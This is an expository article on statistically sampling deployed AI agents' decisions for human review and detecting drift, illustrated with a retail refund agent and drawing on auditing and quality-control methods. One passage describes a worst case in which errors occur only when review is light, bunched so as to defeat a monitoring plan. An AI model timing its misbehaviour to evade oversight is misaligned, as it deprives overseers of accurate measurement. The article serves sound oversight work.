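# Sampled human review and drift detection for deployed AI agents

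## What a sample of reviewed decisions can show

Sampled human review means having people check some of an AI agent's decisions and using what they find to judge the rest. Drift detection means noticing when the agent's behaviour changes. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that does a job by calling tools, for example to look up an order, read a policy document or send a payment. The organisation using the agent, called the deployer, must decide how much of the agent's output people should check. Much of the answer comes from short calculations that auditors and medical statisticians were using decades before AI agents existed.

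A retailer might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent finds the customer's order, applies the returns policy, then pays, refuses or passes the case to a member of staff. It might settle 100,000 requests a month and will get some of them wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists faults for a grader to flag in customer service: refunding more than the customer paid, opening an account on the basis of a name alone, and making an unauthorised exception because the customer pleaded or threatened to complain. Declining a cancellation that policy forbids counts as correct, even if the customer is unhappy. The retailer wants to know how often the agent makes mistakes and whether that rate is changing.

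### Why launch tests and full checking fall short

The retailer will have tested the agent before launch, probably with another language model playing the customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how misleading such tests can be. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 airline and retail service tasks from a standard benchmark, keeping the agent and the automatic scoring the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. The simulated customers were easy to serve because they volunteered their details at once, stayed polite and seldom pushed back. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users than it did with people, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to the models' difficulty following the task instructions.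 The people were paid volunteers following a script, so the 63.6% doesn't measure how the agent performs in use either. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which compared simulated and real users on 115 retail tasks with a different agent model, also concluded that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones.

Better simulation would not close the gap entirely. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards agency NIST, points out that controlled tests cannot reproduce the conditions of real use and that a model may respond differently to the same input each time. Tests can also miss an important fault. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) summarises an analysis of three prominent deployment failures. In each, internal assessments had judged the agent capable, but the agent then went ahead when a necessary condition had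 not been met, a fault that none of the metrics covered.

At the other extreme, the retailer could have a person check every refund, but it would then lose much of the benefit of using the agent. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a live support agent that answers questions about a referral programme. It can look things up but cannot pay anyone. In a randomised comparison, the new agent finished 80.8% of conversations without help from staff, compared with 63.3% for the existing scripted bot, and operator time per customer fell from about 134 seconds to 93. Requiring somebody to read every conversation would probably cancel that 41-second saving.

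Auditors face the same trade-off under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of US public companies. They weigh the cost and time of examining everything against the harm a wrong conclusion from a sample could do. If that comparison does not justify accepting some uncertainty, they have to examine every item. Most refunds are small enough to justify sampling.

### Decisions, errors and samples

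A *decision* is one unit of the agent's work that a person could judge right or wrong. Here, it is one refund request settled. The *error rate* is the share of all the agent's decisions, reviewed or not, that are wrong by the deployer's standard. The deployer can't observe this rate directly unless somebody checks every decision, and it means little until the standard is written down. In the trial by Stoianov and colleagues, assessors found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments, against a limit of 5%. When they counted errors of every kind in a separate review, the figure was 9.3%. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the human customers thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check scored as failures.

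*Prior review* happens before a decision takes effect, as when a refund waits for someone's approval. It can stop mistakes but causes delay. *Retrospective review* happens after the decision takes effect, when the refund has already been paid, so it can only measure mistakes and sometimes reverse them. The arithmetic is the same for both, provided that reviewers record what the agent proposed rather than the corrected version.

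A *random sample* is a set of decisions picked by chance alone. In the simplest design, each decision has the same chance of being picked. The *review fraction* is the share of decisions that people check. A *baseline* is a measurement of behaviour, such as the results of the first 1,000 reviews, that the deployer compares later behaviour with. Rao and colleagues list setting baselines and alarm thresholds among the gaps in current practice, which suggests that many deployers lack a baseline.

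### The arithmetic of a clean sample

Let p be the error rate and n the number of decisions reviewed. If chance picks the decisions from a large pool, each review resembles the toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability p. The number of errors found then follows the binomial distribution. The probability of finding exactly k errors is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n reviews turn up the errors.

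Suppose the reviewers find nothing wrong. With k = 0 the expression shrinks to (1 − p)^n, the chance of a clean run. High error rates make a clean run improbable, so a clean run is evidence against them. The 95% *upper bound* is the error rate at which a clean run would have had a chance of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 250 clean reviews this comes to 1.19%, and for 1,000 to 0.30%.

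The 95% is a property of the method, which over many samples gives bounds at or above the true error rate at least 95% of the time. A sample with no errors does not show that the agent makes none. An agent that gets one refund in 200 wrong will still show no errors in 250 reviews about 29% of the time, even though it makes about 500 mistakes a month.

Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The condition becomes n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to keep this "rule of three" in mind when they read reports of operations without complications. They credit it to the statistician Hanley and recommend it for n above 30. The rule always errs slightly on the cautious side, giving 10% at n = 30 where the exact answer is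 9.5%. It also gives the sample size needed to support a claim. A retailer that wants to say "fewer than one in a thousand" needs about 3,000 clean reviews. The audit standard has a similar worked example, in which 60 items without a fault are acceptable evidence when the tolerable rate is 5%. The exact bound for 60 is 4.9%.

Once reviewers find errors, the same reasoning applies with a longer sum. The upper bound is the error rate at which there would have been a 5% chance of finding that many errors or fewer. This is the Clopper–Pearson method. One error in 250 reviews gives a bound of about 1.9%. Each clean review lowers the bound a little, and each error raises it sharply. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern when the method is applied to model outputs. The lower end of the interval stays at zero until reviewers find the first error,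 which can take a very large sample when errors are rare.

The textbook 95% interval for an error rate is q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the observed error rate and n is the number of reviews. When reviewers find no errors, this interval has zero width, so it can't give a useful upper limit. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this failure and also finds that, in simulations with 100 test items, nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide, but for a deployer who wants an upper limit on errors, an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow. The code printed in the paper returns two-sided intervals, which leave 2.5% at each end. For 250 reviews with no errors, its Clopper–Pearson upper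 limit is therefore 1.5%, rather than the 1.2% given by a one-sided 95% limit.

### Why the number matters more than the fraction

The formula does not include the size of the pool because the coin-toss model treats the pool as infinite. Correcting for a finite pool makes a noticeable difference only when the sample is a large part of the pool. The table applies this correction and assumes that no review finds a problem.

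| Decisions in the month | Upper bound after 250 reviews | Reviews at a fraction of 1% | Upper bound after those reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 10 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2% | 10,000 | 0.03% |

Checking a quarter of a small operation's refunds gives hardly more certainty than checking the same number at a very large operation, even if that is only one in 4,000. A policy of reviewing 1% therefore gives the small operation almost no information. A table in the PCAOB standard lists the number of items as having "virtually no effect on sample size unless population is very small".

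The fraction reviewed still matters for correcting mistakes, because reviewers can fix only the ones they see. A retailer that checks 1% of refunds at random will catch about 1% of the wrong ones. The same error rate also does more harm when there are more decisions. An error rate of 1.2% across a million refunds means 12,000 bad decisions, which may be reason enough for a large deployer to want a tighter bound.

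### What the arithmetic assumes

Random selection matters most. A retailer that reviews only the refunds customers complain about will probably overstate its error rate, and one that reviews only a quiet Monday morning may understate it. Adding more reviews of the same kind corrects neither error. The list reviewers sample from also matters. According to the audit standard, an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. Similarly, a reviewer who samples the ledger of paid refunds will never see a case where the agent wrongly turned a customer away. Stoianov and colleagues, who took more care than most, drew conversations at random regardless of outcome and hid from the assessors which system had produced each one.

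Independence is a more awkward condition because errors tend to cluster. For example, one mislabelled product can cause errors in every refund that involves it. If reviewers pick decisions individually at random from the month's full list, the bound for that month still holds. It fails if they pull whole batches. Suppose 250 reviews consist of 25 batches of ten, and the decisions in each batch are either all correct or all wrong. The retailer then has only 25 independent pieces of evidence, and the bound is 11%, not 1.2%. Clustering also weakens any inference from this month to the next, since next month may have a different mislabelled product. Bowyer and colleagues found that with few clusters, even the standard correction for clustering gave intervals that missed the true value too often.

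The bound also applies only to the system that produced the sample. If the retailer changed the underlying model after 200 of the 250 reviews, the new version's 50 clean reviews give a bound of 5.8%, which is higher than the bound from pooling all 250.

Finally, the model assumes the reviewer's verdict is always correct. If the reviewer catches only half of the real errors, the upper bound on the error rate after 250 clean reviews doubles to 2.4%. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when enterprise agents qualify for deployment, found that achievable reliability depended more on the assumed quality of human review than on the agents' capability.

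### Three sources of drift

*Drift* is a change over time in an agent's behaviour or error rate. It can result from a change in the inputs, the standard of correctness or the agent itself.

An agent's error rate can rise because its inputs change, even if the agent itself doesn't. Suppose the refund agent consistently errs on 0.5% of ordinary returns and 5% of gift returns. If gift returns grow from 4% of requests in November to 30% in January, the overall error rate rises from about 0.7% to nearly 1.9%.

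When a standard changes, behaviour that was correct can become wrong. If the retailer shortens its returns window from 60 days to 30 and the agent keeps applying the old rule, its decisions will look the same as before, but many will now be errors. Reviewers who are also using the old policy will approve them.

The agent itself changes when the deployer or a supplier alters its model, prompt, tools or memory. Stoianov and colleagues had assessors review 800 live conversations for each of several agents trained from one base model. Critical errors appeared in 3.1% of conversations for one training method and 0.9% for the method they chose. In a separate offline test of the untrained base model, a rewritten prompt lowered the share of answers flagged as unsupported or rule-breaking from 68.6% to 58.6%. It also lowered the share of responses that met the customer's need from 89.0% to 84.8%,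 so a deployer who tracked only one of these measures would have misread the change.

Memory is the least visible route to drift, because nobody has to edit anything. Some agents store notes from past conversations and consult them later. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test set of constructed scenarios, includes an agent that remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and starts giving them for goods the customer signed for. In another scenario, the agent picks up from a forum the idea that customers with many returns are cheats, and starts declining them automatically. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each of its scenarios with no memory, with neutral memories and with biased ones. Biased memories degraded the agents' tool calls in every model tested, while neutral ones did little damage. Because the experimenters planted the bias, the result shows that memory can shift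 an agent's behaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

Statistical tests for change can help distinguish a real rise in errors from chance, but they cannot by themselves identify its cause. After the launch of the referral agent, reviewers recorded some kind of error in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, or 12.07%, compared with 9.3% in the trial. The trial figure came from at most 747 conversations, so its margin of error is at least two percentage points either way. Stoianov and colleagues caution that the mix of traffic and how conversations were sampled may have differed between the two periods, so the rise could reflect a worse agent, harder questions or a change in sampling.

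## The theory of choosing which decisions to review

A simple random sample gives every decision the same chance of review, and so far the results have served only to measure the agent. A deployer also has to decide how to respond when reviewers find errors, and whether to check some kinds of decisions more heavily than others. From the 1920s onwards, factory inspectors developed rules for responding to errors. Around the same time, survey statisticians worked out how to sample some groups more heavily without distorting the overall result.

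### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, asked how a buyer could judge a batch of goods without inspecting all of it. In the simplest form of their method, *acceptance sampling*, the inspector checks n items drawn at random and accepts the batch if at most c are faulty. For the retailer, a batch might be the 3,000 or so refunds that the agent proposes in a day and pays overnight.

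If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of accepting a batch is the binomial probability of finding c errors or fewer:

P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = 0 to c.

Plotting this chance against p gives the plan's acceptance curve, which engineers call the operating characteristic curve. The table gives points on the curves of three plans.

| True error rate | 200 reviews, at most 2 errors | 200 reviews, no errors | 800 reviews, at most 8 errors |
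|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | 37% | 98% |
| 1% | 68% | 13% | 59% |
| 2% | 24% | 2% | 2% |
| 3% | 6% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* presents the choice of n and c as a balance between the supplier, who wants good batches accepted, and the customer, who wants bad ones rejected. The retailer has both interests. Suppose it considers an error rate of 0.5% acceptable and 2% unacceptable. Under the plan that allows two errors in 200, it would reject 8% of good days, or more than two a month, and accept 24% of bad ones. Allowing no errors would reject nearly all the bad days but also 63% of the good ones. Reducing both kinds of mistake requires more reviews, and the 800-review plan costs four times as much.

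Acceptance is also limited evidence of a low error rate. A day that passes with two errors in 200 reviewed decisions is still compatible with an error rate as high as 3.1%, by the exact upper bound.

Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, describes what happened to rejected batches under Dodge and Romig's scheme. Inspectors checked every item and replaced the faulty ones, so the quality of what reached the customer depended on the plan as well as on the factory. With daily batches of 3,000 and the plan that allows two errors in 200, the average error rate after correction is p × P(accept) × 2,800/3,000, where p is the agent's own error rate. The corrected rate is 0.43% when p is 0.5%, peaks at about 0.64% when p is near 1.1%, and falls to 0.17% when p is 3%, because by then the retailer is rechecking almost every batch by hand. The peak is the worst long-run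 average that customers can face, whatever the agent's error rate. Girshick objected that when quality is poor, inspectors do far more work than is needed to keep errors under the limit.

### Dodge's plan for a continuous stream

Batch sampling works poorly for an agent if customers expect an answer within minutes. Harold Dodge's *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (1943) describes a plan for goods that come off a production line one at a time. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) sets out the plan's rules and the formulas behind it. When the plan is applied to an agent, the reviewer checks every decision until i in a row are right, then checks only a random fraction f. After finding an error, the reviewer goes back to checking every decision.

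The average fraction reviewed follows from the lengths of the two phases. Write q for 1 − p, and let E(i) be the average number of decisions it takes to see i right in a row. The reviewer must first reach a run of i − 1 and then check one more decision, which is wrong with probability p and sends the count back to zero. So

E(i) = E(i − 1) + 1 + p × E(i), which gives E(i) = (E(i − 1) + 1)/q.

Starting from E(0) = 0, this adds up to an average full-review phase of u = (1 − q^i)/(p × q^i) decisions. In the sampling phase, the chance that a given decision is both wrong and reviewed is f × p. The phase therefore lasts v = 1/(fp) decisions on average, of which the reviewer checks 1/p. Dividing the decisions reviewed by all the decisions in one full cycle gives

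(u + 1/p)/(u + v) = f/(f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i).

The table works this out for i = 100 and f = 0.1.

| True error rate | Average full-review phase | Average sampling phase | Fraction reviewed | Error rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 decisions | 10,000 decisions | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 173 decisions | 1,000 decisions | 23% | 0.77% |
| 5% | 3,358 decisions | 200 decisions | 95% | 0.25% |

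Review rises as the agent gets worse, without anyone having to estimate the error rate. The error rate after correction peaks at about 1.1%, when the agent gets about 2.1% of decisions wrong. Staffing is difficult because the reviewers' workload would jump from about 11,000 refunds a month to 95,000 if the retailer's agent went from a 0.1% error rate to 5%. The switch from sampling also comes late, because reviewers see only one error in ten during sampling. On average, they miss nine wrong decisions before they find the first, whatever the error rate.

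Hryniewicz thinks the plan's weakest point is that it returns to full review after a single error. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, the retailer would go back to checking everything about ten times a month. Dodge later proposed a version that resumes full review only if a second error turns up within the next k decisions. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011), an industrial standard based on an American military one, gives tables for five plans of this family, one of which lowers the sampling fraction further after a good record.

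A stricter variant, which Hryniewicz credits to Belyaev, may suit AI agents better. During full review, each error adds another i decisions to the number that reviewers still have to check. If i × p is 1 or more, the process eventually enters a full-review phase that never ends. With i = 100, this would happen to any agent that is wrong at least 1% of the time. A retailer would presumably withdraw or repair such an agent first, but the rule at least stops a bad agent from returning to light review after a lucky run.

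### What Dodge's plan takes for granted

Dodge assumed that the error rate is constant and that errors occur independently. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the errors that get through when neither assumption holds, although the limit is different. Hryniewicz gives this limit as (1 − f)/(1 + if). For i = 100 and f = 0.1, it is 8.2%, compared with 1.1% for a stable process.

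In the worst case behind that figure, an "evil demon" knows which phase the reviewer is in and makes every decision right during full review and wrong during sampling. Each cycle then has 100 right decisions followed by an average of ten wrong ones, of which the reviewer catches one. Nine uncorrected errors in 110 decisions is 8.2%. Hryniewicz notes that critics find these conditions hardly realistic. But a retailer could come close to them by accident if it did full reviews in office hours and sampled overnight, when customers with harder problems write in.

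Girshick describes plans that keep the average error rate below a chosen limit without assuming that the process is stable. The US Census Bureau used one to control mistakes by clerks coding forms and punching cards, which is closer to an agent's work than most factory inspection is. The bureau divided the work into runs of k items and checked one item at random from each run. When the checkers had found m errors, they restarted the count if it had taken at least N checks. If it had taken only n checks, fewer than N, they first examined every item in the next N − n runs. The average error rate left in the work cannot exceed (k − 1)/k × m/N. With k = 10, m = 3 and N = 300, the limit is 0.9%, and if the third error came at the 120th check, the clerks' next 1,800 items would get full review. Girshick adds that a long-run average can hide bad patches, since someone trying to defeat the plan could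 still bunch errors together without breaking the limit.

The most important assumption for AI agents is that reviewers can correct the errors they find. All the corrected error rates given above depend on it. Mikami (1956), in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, states a related restriction, that Dodge's plan applies only where inspection does not destroy the item. When reviewers check an agent's decisions afterwards, they often cannot correct the errors. The retailer can pay a refund that the agent wrongly refused, and it may recover an overpayment, but it cannot take back a home address that the agent gave to a stranger. For irreversible actions, a 5% error rate stays at 5% even when reviewers check 95% of the decisions afterwards. The plan can still measure the error rate and raise an alarm. Its limit on errors holds only if review comes before the action,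 and at a 5% error rate that would make 95% of customers wait for a human reviewer.

### Dividing decisions into groups

Both the batch plans and Dodge's treat all decisions alike, but a retailer knows before any review that some refunds carry more risk, such as large ones or those for lost parcels. It might ask an experienced manager to pick a set that covers the range. Statisticians argued over this kind of choice in the 1920s. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) discusses how the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani kept a sample of the 1921 census before the original forms were destroyed. They deliberately selected 29 of the country's 214 districts to represent the whole. Neyman set out to examine the assumptions behind such *purposive selection* and expected confidence in it to fall. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history published by Statistics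 Canada, credits him with showing that random sampling within groups was preferable. A manager's selection can match the month's refunds on every feature the manager thinks of and still differ from them on the feature that causes errors.

In *stratified sampling*, the retailer divides its decisions into groups, called strata, and samples at random within each. It then averages the groups' observed error rates, weighting each by the group's share of all decisions. If group h has share W, true error rate p and n reviews, it adds roughly

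W² × p(1 − p)/n

to the variance of the overall estimate. One more review in the group reduces that term by about W² × p(1 − p)/n². The best split makes this saving equal in every group, since otherwise moving a review from one group to another would help. That happens when n is proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)). This rule is *Neyman allocation*. It sends reviews to groups that are large and to groups whose results are hard to predict.

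Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 refunds are risky, and the agent gets 2% of those wrong and about 0.56% of the other 9,000. The retailer can review 680 refunds. Neyman allocation assigns about 118 reviews to risky refunds and 562 to routine ones. Proportional allocation, which divides reviews by group size, assigns 68 to risky refunds. The standard error of the overall error rate is 0.30 percentage points under Neyman allocation and 0.31 under proportional allocation, so Neyman allocation is hardly worth the extra effort here.

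*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in simulated audits of a language model's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions. The researchers grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and drew a sample of 200 to check, repeating the draw 5,000 times. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation, even though the Neyman version used the true spread within each group. A simple random sample of 200 would have given about 2.8. Taking equal numbers from each group was much worse, at 4.56 points, because it put too many reviews into tiny groups and too few into large ones. A deployer who checks "50 from each category" for fairness makes the same mistake, at least if the aim is to estimate the overall rate.

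Grouping can save much more when errors are concentrated. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) audited 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, where corrections clustered strongly by camera station. They grouped the records by species label and station, and directed expert checks to the groups where size and uncertainty were greatest. A median of 603 checks was enough to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points. An older method with the same guarantee needed 4,021 checks, and the ordinary formula for a simple random sample required 1,481 even with the true variance. The comparison with simple random sampling is a better guide to what uneven sampling can save, because the older method also used different statistics.

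Neyman allocation requires the error rates the retailer is trying to estimate. The usual remedy is a pilot sample, which uses up some reviews and gives only rough estimates. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) reports simulations in which checking every kind of task at the same rate (proportional allocation) gave a variance 7.7% above that of the ideal allocation. Learning the allocation from a pilot reduced this gap only to 7.6% with 20,000 agent runs, and to 1.8% with 500,000. Most deployers could start with proportional allocation and lose little precision.

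The calculation changes if some errors cost more than others. In an example from Lin and colleagues, labelling a cow as a lion can inflate a landowner's biodiversity payment, while confusing two common antelopes might hardly affect it. If the retailer wants to estimate money lost rather than the number of mistakes, it multiplies each group's √(p(1 − p)) by the cost of an error in that group. If a mistake on a risky refund cost about 13 times as much as one on a routine refund, the best split of 680 reviews would be 500 for the risky group and 180 for the routine one.

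### Correcting for unequal review fractions

Suppose the retailer adopts that split. It reviews 50% of the 1,000 risky decisions (500) and finds 10 errors. It also reviews 2% of the 9,000 routine decisions (180) and finds 1 error. Dividing 11 errors by 680 reviews gives a raw rate of 1.6%, which is misleading because risky decisions make up about three-quarters of the reviews but a tenth of all decisions.

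The correction is to count each error as one divided by the chance that its decision had of being reviewed. An error among the risky decisions counts as 1/0.5 = 2, since for each one found there is probably another that nobody looked at. An error among the routine decisions counts as 1/0.02 = 50. The estimate is then

(10 × 2 + 1 × 50)/10,000 = 70/10,000 = 0.7%.

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, from *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952). It works even if every decision has a different chance of review, as long as the deployer knows each chance and none is zero. With fixed groups, as here, it gives the same answer as the stratified average.

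A single routine error supplies 50 of the 70. If the reviewers had drawn a correct refund instead of that one, the estimate would have been 0.2%, and with one more routine error it would have been 1.2%. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026), a paper on using a small audit to correct measurement errors, warns more generally that low review chances produce large weights and unstable corrections.

Concentrating reviews on risky refunds raises the upper bound on the overall error rate. Because the weights differ, the exact formula for a simple sample does not apply to the pooled reviews, but the retailer can compute a bound for each group and combine them. At 97.5% confidence for each, so that both hold together at least 95% of the time, the bounds are about 3.7% for risky decisions and 3.1% for routine ones, which makes 3.1% overall. If 680 reviews drawn at random from the whole month had found five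 errors, the estimate would also have been 0.7%, but the upper bound would have been only 1.5%. Concentrating on risky refunds thus roughly doubles the bound, but it also roughly doubles the number of errors that reviewers find and can correct. A deployer should decide whether it wants to correct more errors or have a tighter bound before setting the fractions.

Weighting also requires recording each decision's chance of review at the time of selection. *Don't Match the Noise* leaves open the question of how to recover these chances afterwards when experts chose the cases or people gathered them opportunistically. Dodge's plan is easier to correct because the chance is always either 1 or f. Without the correction, its reviews will overstate the error rate of an agent whose quality varies, because full review happens mostly when the agent is performing badly.

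A prediction for every decision, perhaps from an automated grader, can make the estimate less noisy. Ameur and colleagues average the predictions over all decisions, then add the weighted average of the differences that human reviewers find between prediction and truth. When the predictions are good, these differences are small, so the large weights add less noise. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, provided that the deployer sets the chances of review beforehand and draws the cases independently. On a benchmark of four partly simulated agents, adjusting a grader's scores by its average error rates still left a bias of up to 24.5 percentage points. Adding randomly chosen human reviews reduced the largest bias to below 0.3 points.

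### Why flagged cases cannot stand for the rest

In the scheme that requires the least human effort, people review only the cases that the agent, or a program monitoring it, flags as uncertain. Routine decisions get no random review. The scheme may be a good way to find errors, but it cannot measure how many there are.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that passes some items to reviewers and sets the rest aside. Suppose the retailer flags 1,000 of its 10,000 refunds in a month, checks every flagged refund and finds 20 errors. The other 9,000 could all be right or all be wrong, and the reviewers would see the same results either way. The overall error rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.2% to 90.2%, and no calculation on the review results alone can narrow that range.

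Although 90% is unlikely, there are good reasons to doubt that the 2% error rate among flagged cases is a ceiling for the rest. A deployer could reasonably argue that it is because flagged cases are harder, but this assumes that the agent flags the cases it is more likely to get wrong. Choi and colleagues asked models to rate their own confidence and found that higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy, but that most models were badly overconfident. On a set of questions involving images, the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy was 10.1 percentage points for the best-calibrated model and 59.6 for another. The assumption is weakest after a change. If the returns window changes and an agent still applies the old one, for instance, it will not flag the refunds it now gets wrong, because nothing about those cases lowers its confidence.

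A modest random sample of the unflagged decisions solves the problem. If a reviewer checks 300 of the 9,000 and all are correct, the upper bound on that group's error rate is 1.0%, which amounts to 0.9% of all refunds. Adding the 20 known errors gives an overall bound of 1.1%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also show that no other method can do much better. To rule out m or more errors among N unflagged decisions, a reviewer must check on the order of N/m of them, even after checking every flagged case and even if earlier results can guide which decision to review next. Their results assume that reviewers' verdicts are correct and that the deployer fixed the flagging rule before seeing the audit. If the retailer uses the 300 reviews to improve its flagging rule, it needs a fresh sample to judge the new one.

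Some deployers already combine the two kinds of review. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey and interview study, reports that interviewed teams with automated graders sent low-confidence cases to experts and also drew random samples from the high-confidence ones.

### Setting a random floor

The same reasoning applies to any scheme that uses past results to choose what to review. If a pilot finds no errors in some group, its estimated spread is zero and Neyman allocation gives it no more reviews, so a later fault there would stay hidden. Ameur and colleagues therefore give every case a minimum chance of review, which the allocation rule can only raise. Lin and colleagues get the same protection by allocating a fixed share of reviews in proportion to the number of unchecked records in each group, and the rest where they expect to learn most.

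*The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) reports a simulation in which using past errors to choose which decisions to review gave worse estimates than uniform sampling. The experimenters built pools of 4,000 records and, in one scenario, changed the true outcomes without changing anything visible. With an average of 100 reviews, sampling guided by past errors had a typical error of 0.066, compared with 0.058 for uniform sampling. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the truth 88.9% of the time, compared with 93.9% for uniform sampling. The experimenters designed the scenario to be hard, so the figures don't indicate how often such shifts occur. A third policy, which allowed for the past record being wrong, did about as well as uniform sampling, with a typical error of 0.056.

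As with any sample, the number of reviews matters more than the fraction reviewed. A floor of 1% gives only 90 reviews of the 9,000 unflagged refunds, and even if all 90 are right, the upper bound on that group's error rate is 3.3%.

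## The theory of updating confidence from review results

An upper bound calculated from a single batch of reviews leaves out what the retailer already knew about its agent, which may include launch tests, last month's reviews or long experience with an earlier version. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with new results. The retailer starts with a *prior*, which spreads probability over the possible error rates, and revises it as reviews come in to get the *posterior*.

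### Updating one review at a time

The usual prior for an error rate is the beta distribution. Beta(a, b) gives an error rate of p a weight proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1),

and its average is a/(a + b). Bayes' rule multiplies this weight by the probability of what the reviewer saw, which is p for a wrong decision and 1 − p for a right one. Each error therefore adds 1 to a, and each right decision adds 1 to b. After k errors in n reviews, the posterior is

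Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), gives every error rate the same weight. After 250 reviews that find no errors, it becomes Beta(1, 251), which puts a 95% probability on an error rate below 1.19%. The conventional 95% upper bound is the same to two decimal places, but there the 95% means that the method would give a bound at or above the true error rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. The Bayesian 95% is the probability that this particular agent's error rate is below the bound, and it depends on the prior.

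Suppose one of the retailer's managers trusts the launch tests and starts from Beta(1, 199), while another has seen similar projects go wrong and starts from Beta(2, 38). Both then read the same 250 reviews.

| | Hopeful manager | Sceptical manager |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate before the reviews | 0.5% | 5% |
| Upper bound before the reviews | 1.5% | 11.6% |
| Average after 250 clean reviews | 0.22% | 0.69% |
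| Upper bound after 250 clean reviews | 0.66% | 1.63% |
| Upper bound if one of the 250 is an error | 1.05% | 2.16% |

If company policy requires an upper bound below 1%, 250 clean reviews are enough for the hopeful manager, while the sceptical one needs about 430. More data will bring their estimates together if it includes errors. After 5,000 reviews with 50 errors, their averages would be 0.98% and 1.03%. But after 5,000 clean reviews, the sceptical manager's bound would still be about 1.6 times the hopeful one's, because clean reviews leave a at its prior value.

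The posterior also gives the chance that the next m decisions will all be right. Starting from the flat prior, this chance is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + m) after n clean reviews. After 250 clean reviews, there is about a 50% chance that the next 250 decisions contain no error. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for running time. An observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another 1,000.

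### Stating only part of a prior

Neither manager could easily defend the exact shape of a beta distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that choosing a complete prior adds unjustified assumptions, which affect the answer most when failures are rare. The paper uses *conservative Bayesian inference* instead. The assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, considers every complete prior that fits it, and reports the lowest confidence any of them gives. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) traces the method to a 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues.

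Zhao and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and the maker wants to show that its car is at least as safe. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than that and has no view on how the remaining 10% is spread. Write θ for the 90%, ε for the safer rate, p for the human rate and n for the number of miles without a death. In the worst case, the whole 90% sits exactly at ε, the least safe rate that still meets the goal. The other 10% sits just above p, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to expose. The confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is then

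θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n).

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and the assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1. The clean miles must therefore multiply the odds by 19/9, which takes

n ≈ ln(19/9)/(p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

The conventional method requires 275 million. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence in the safety goal, the odds must grow by a factor of 171, and the requirement rises to 476 million. Being conservative about the unknown part of the prior can therefore still reduce the testing needed, but only if the assessor has good reason to be confident at the start.

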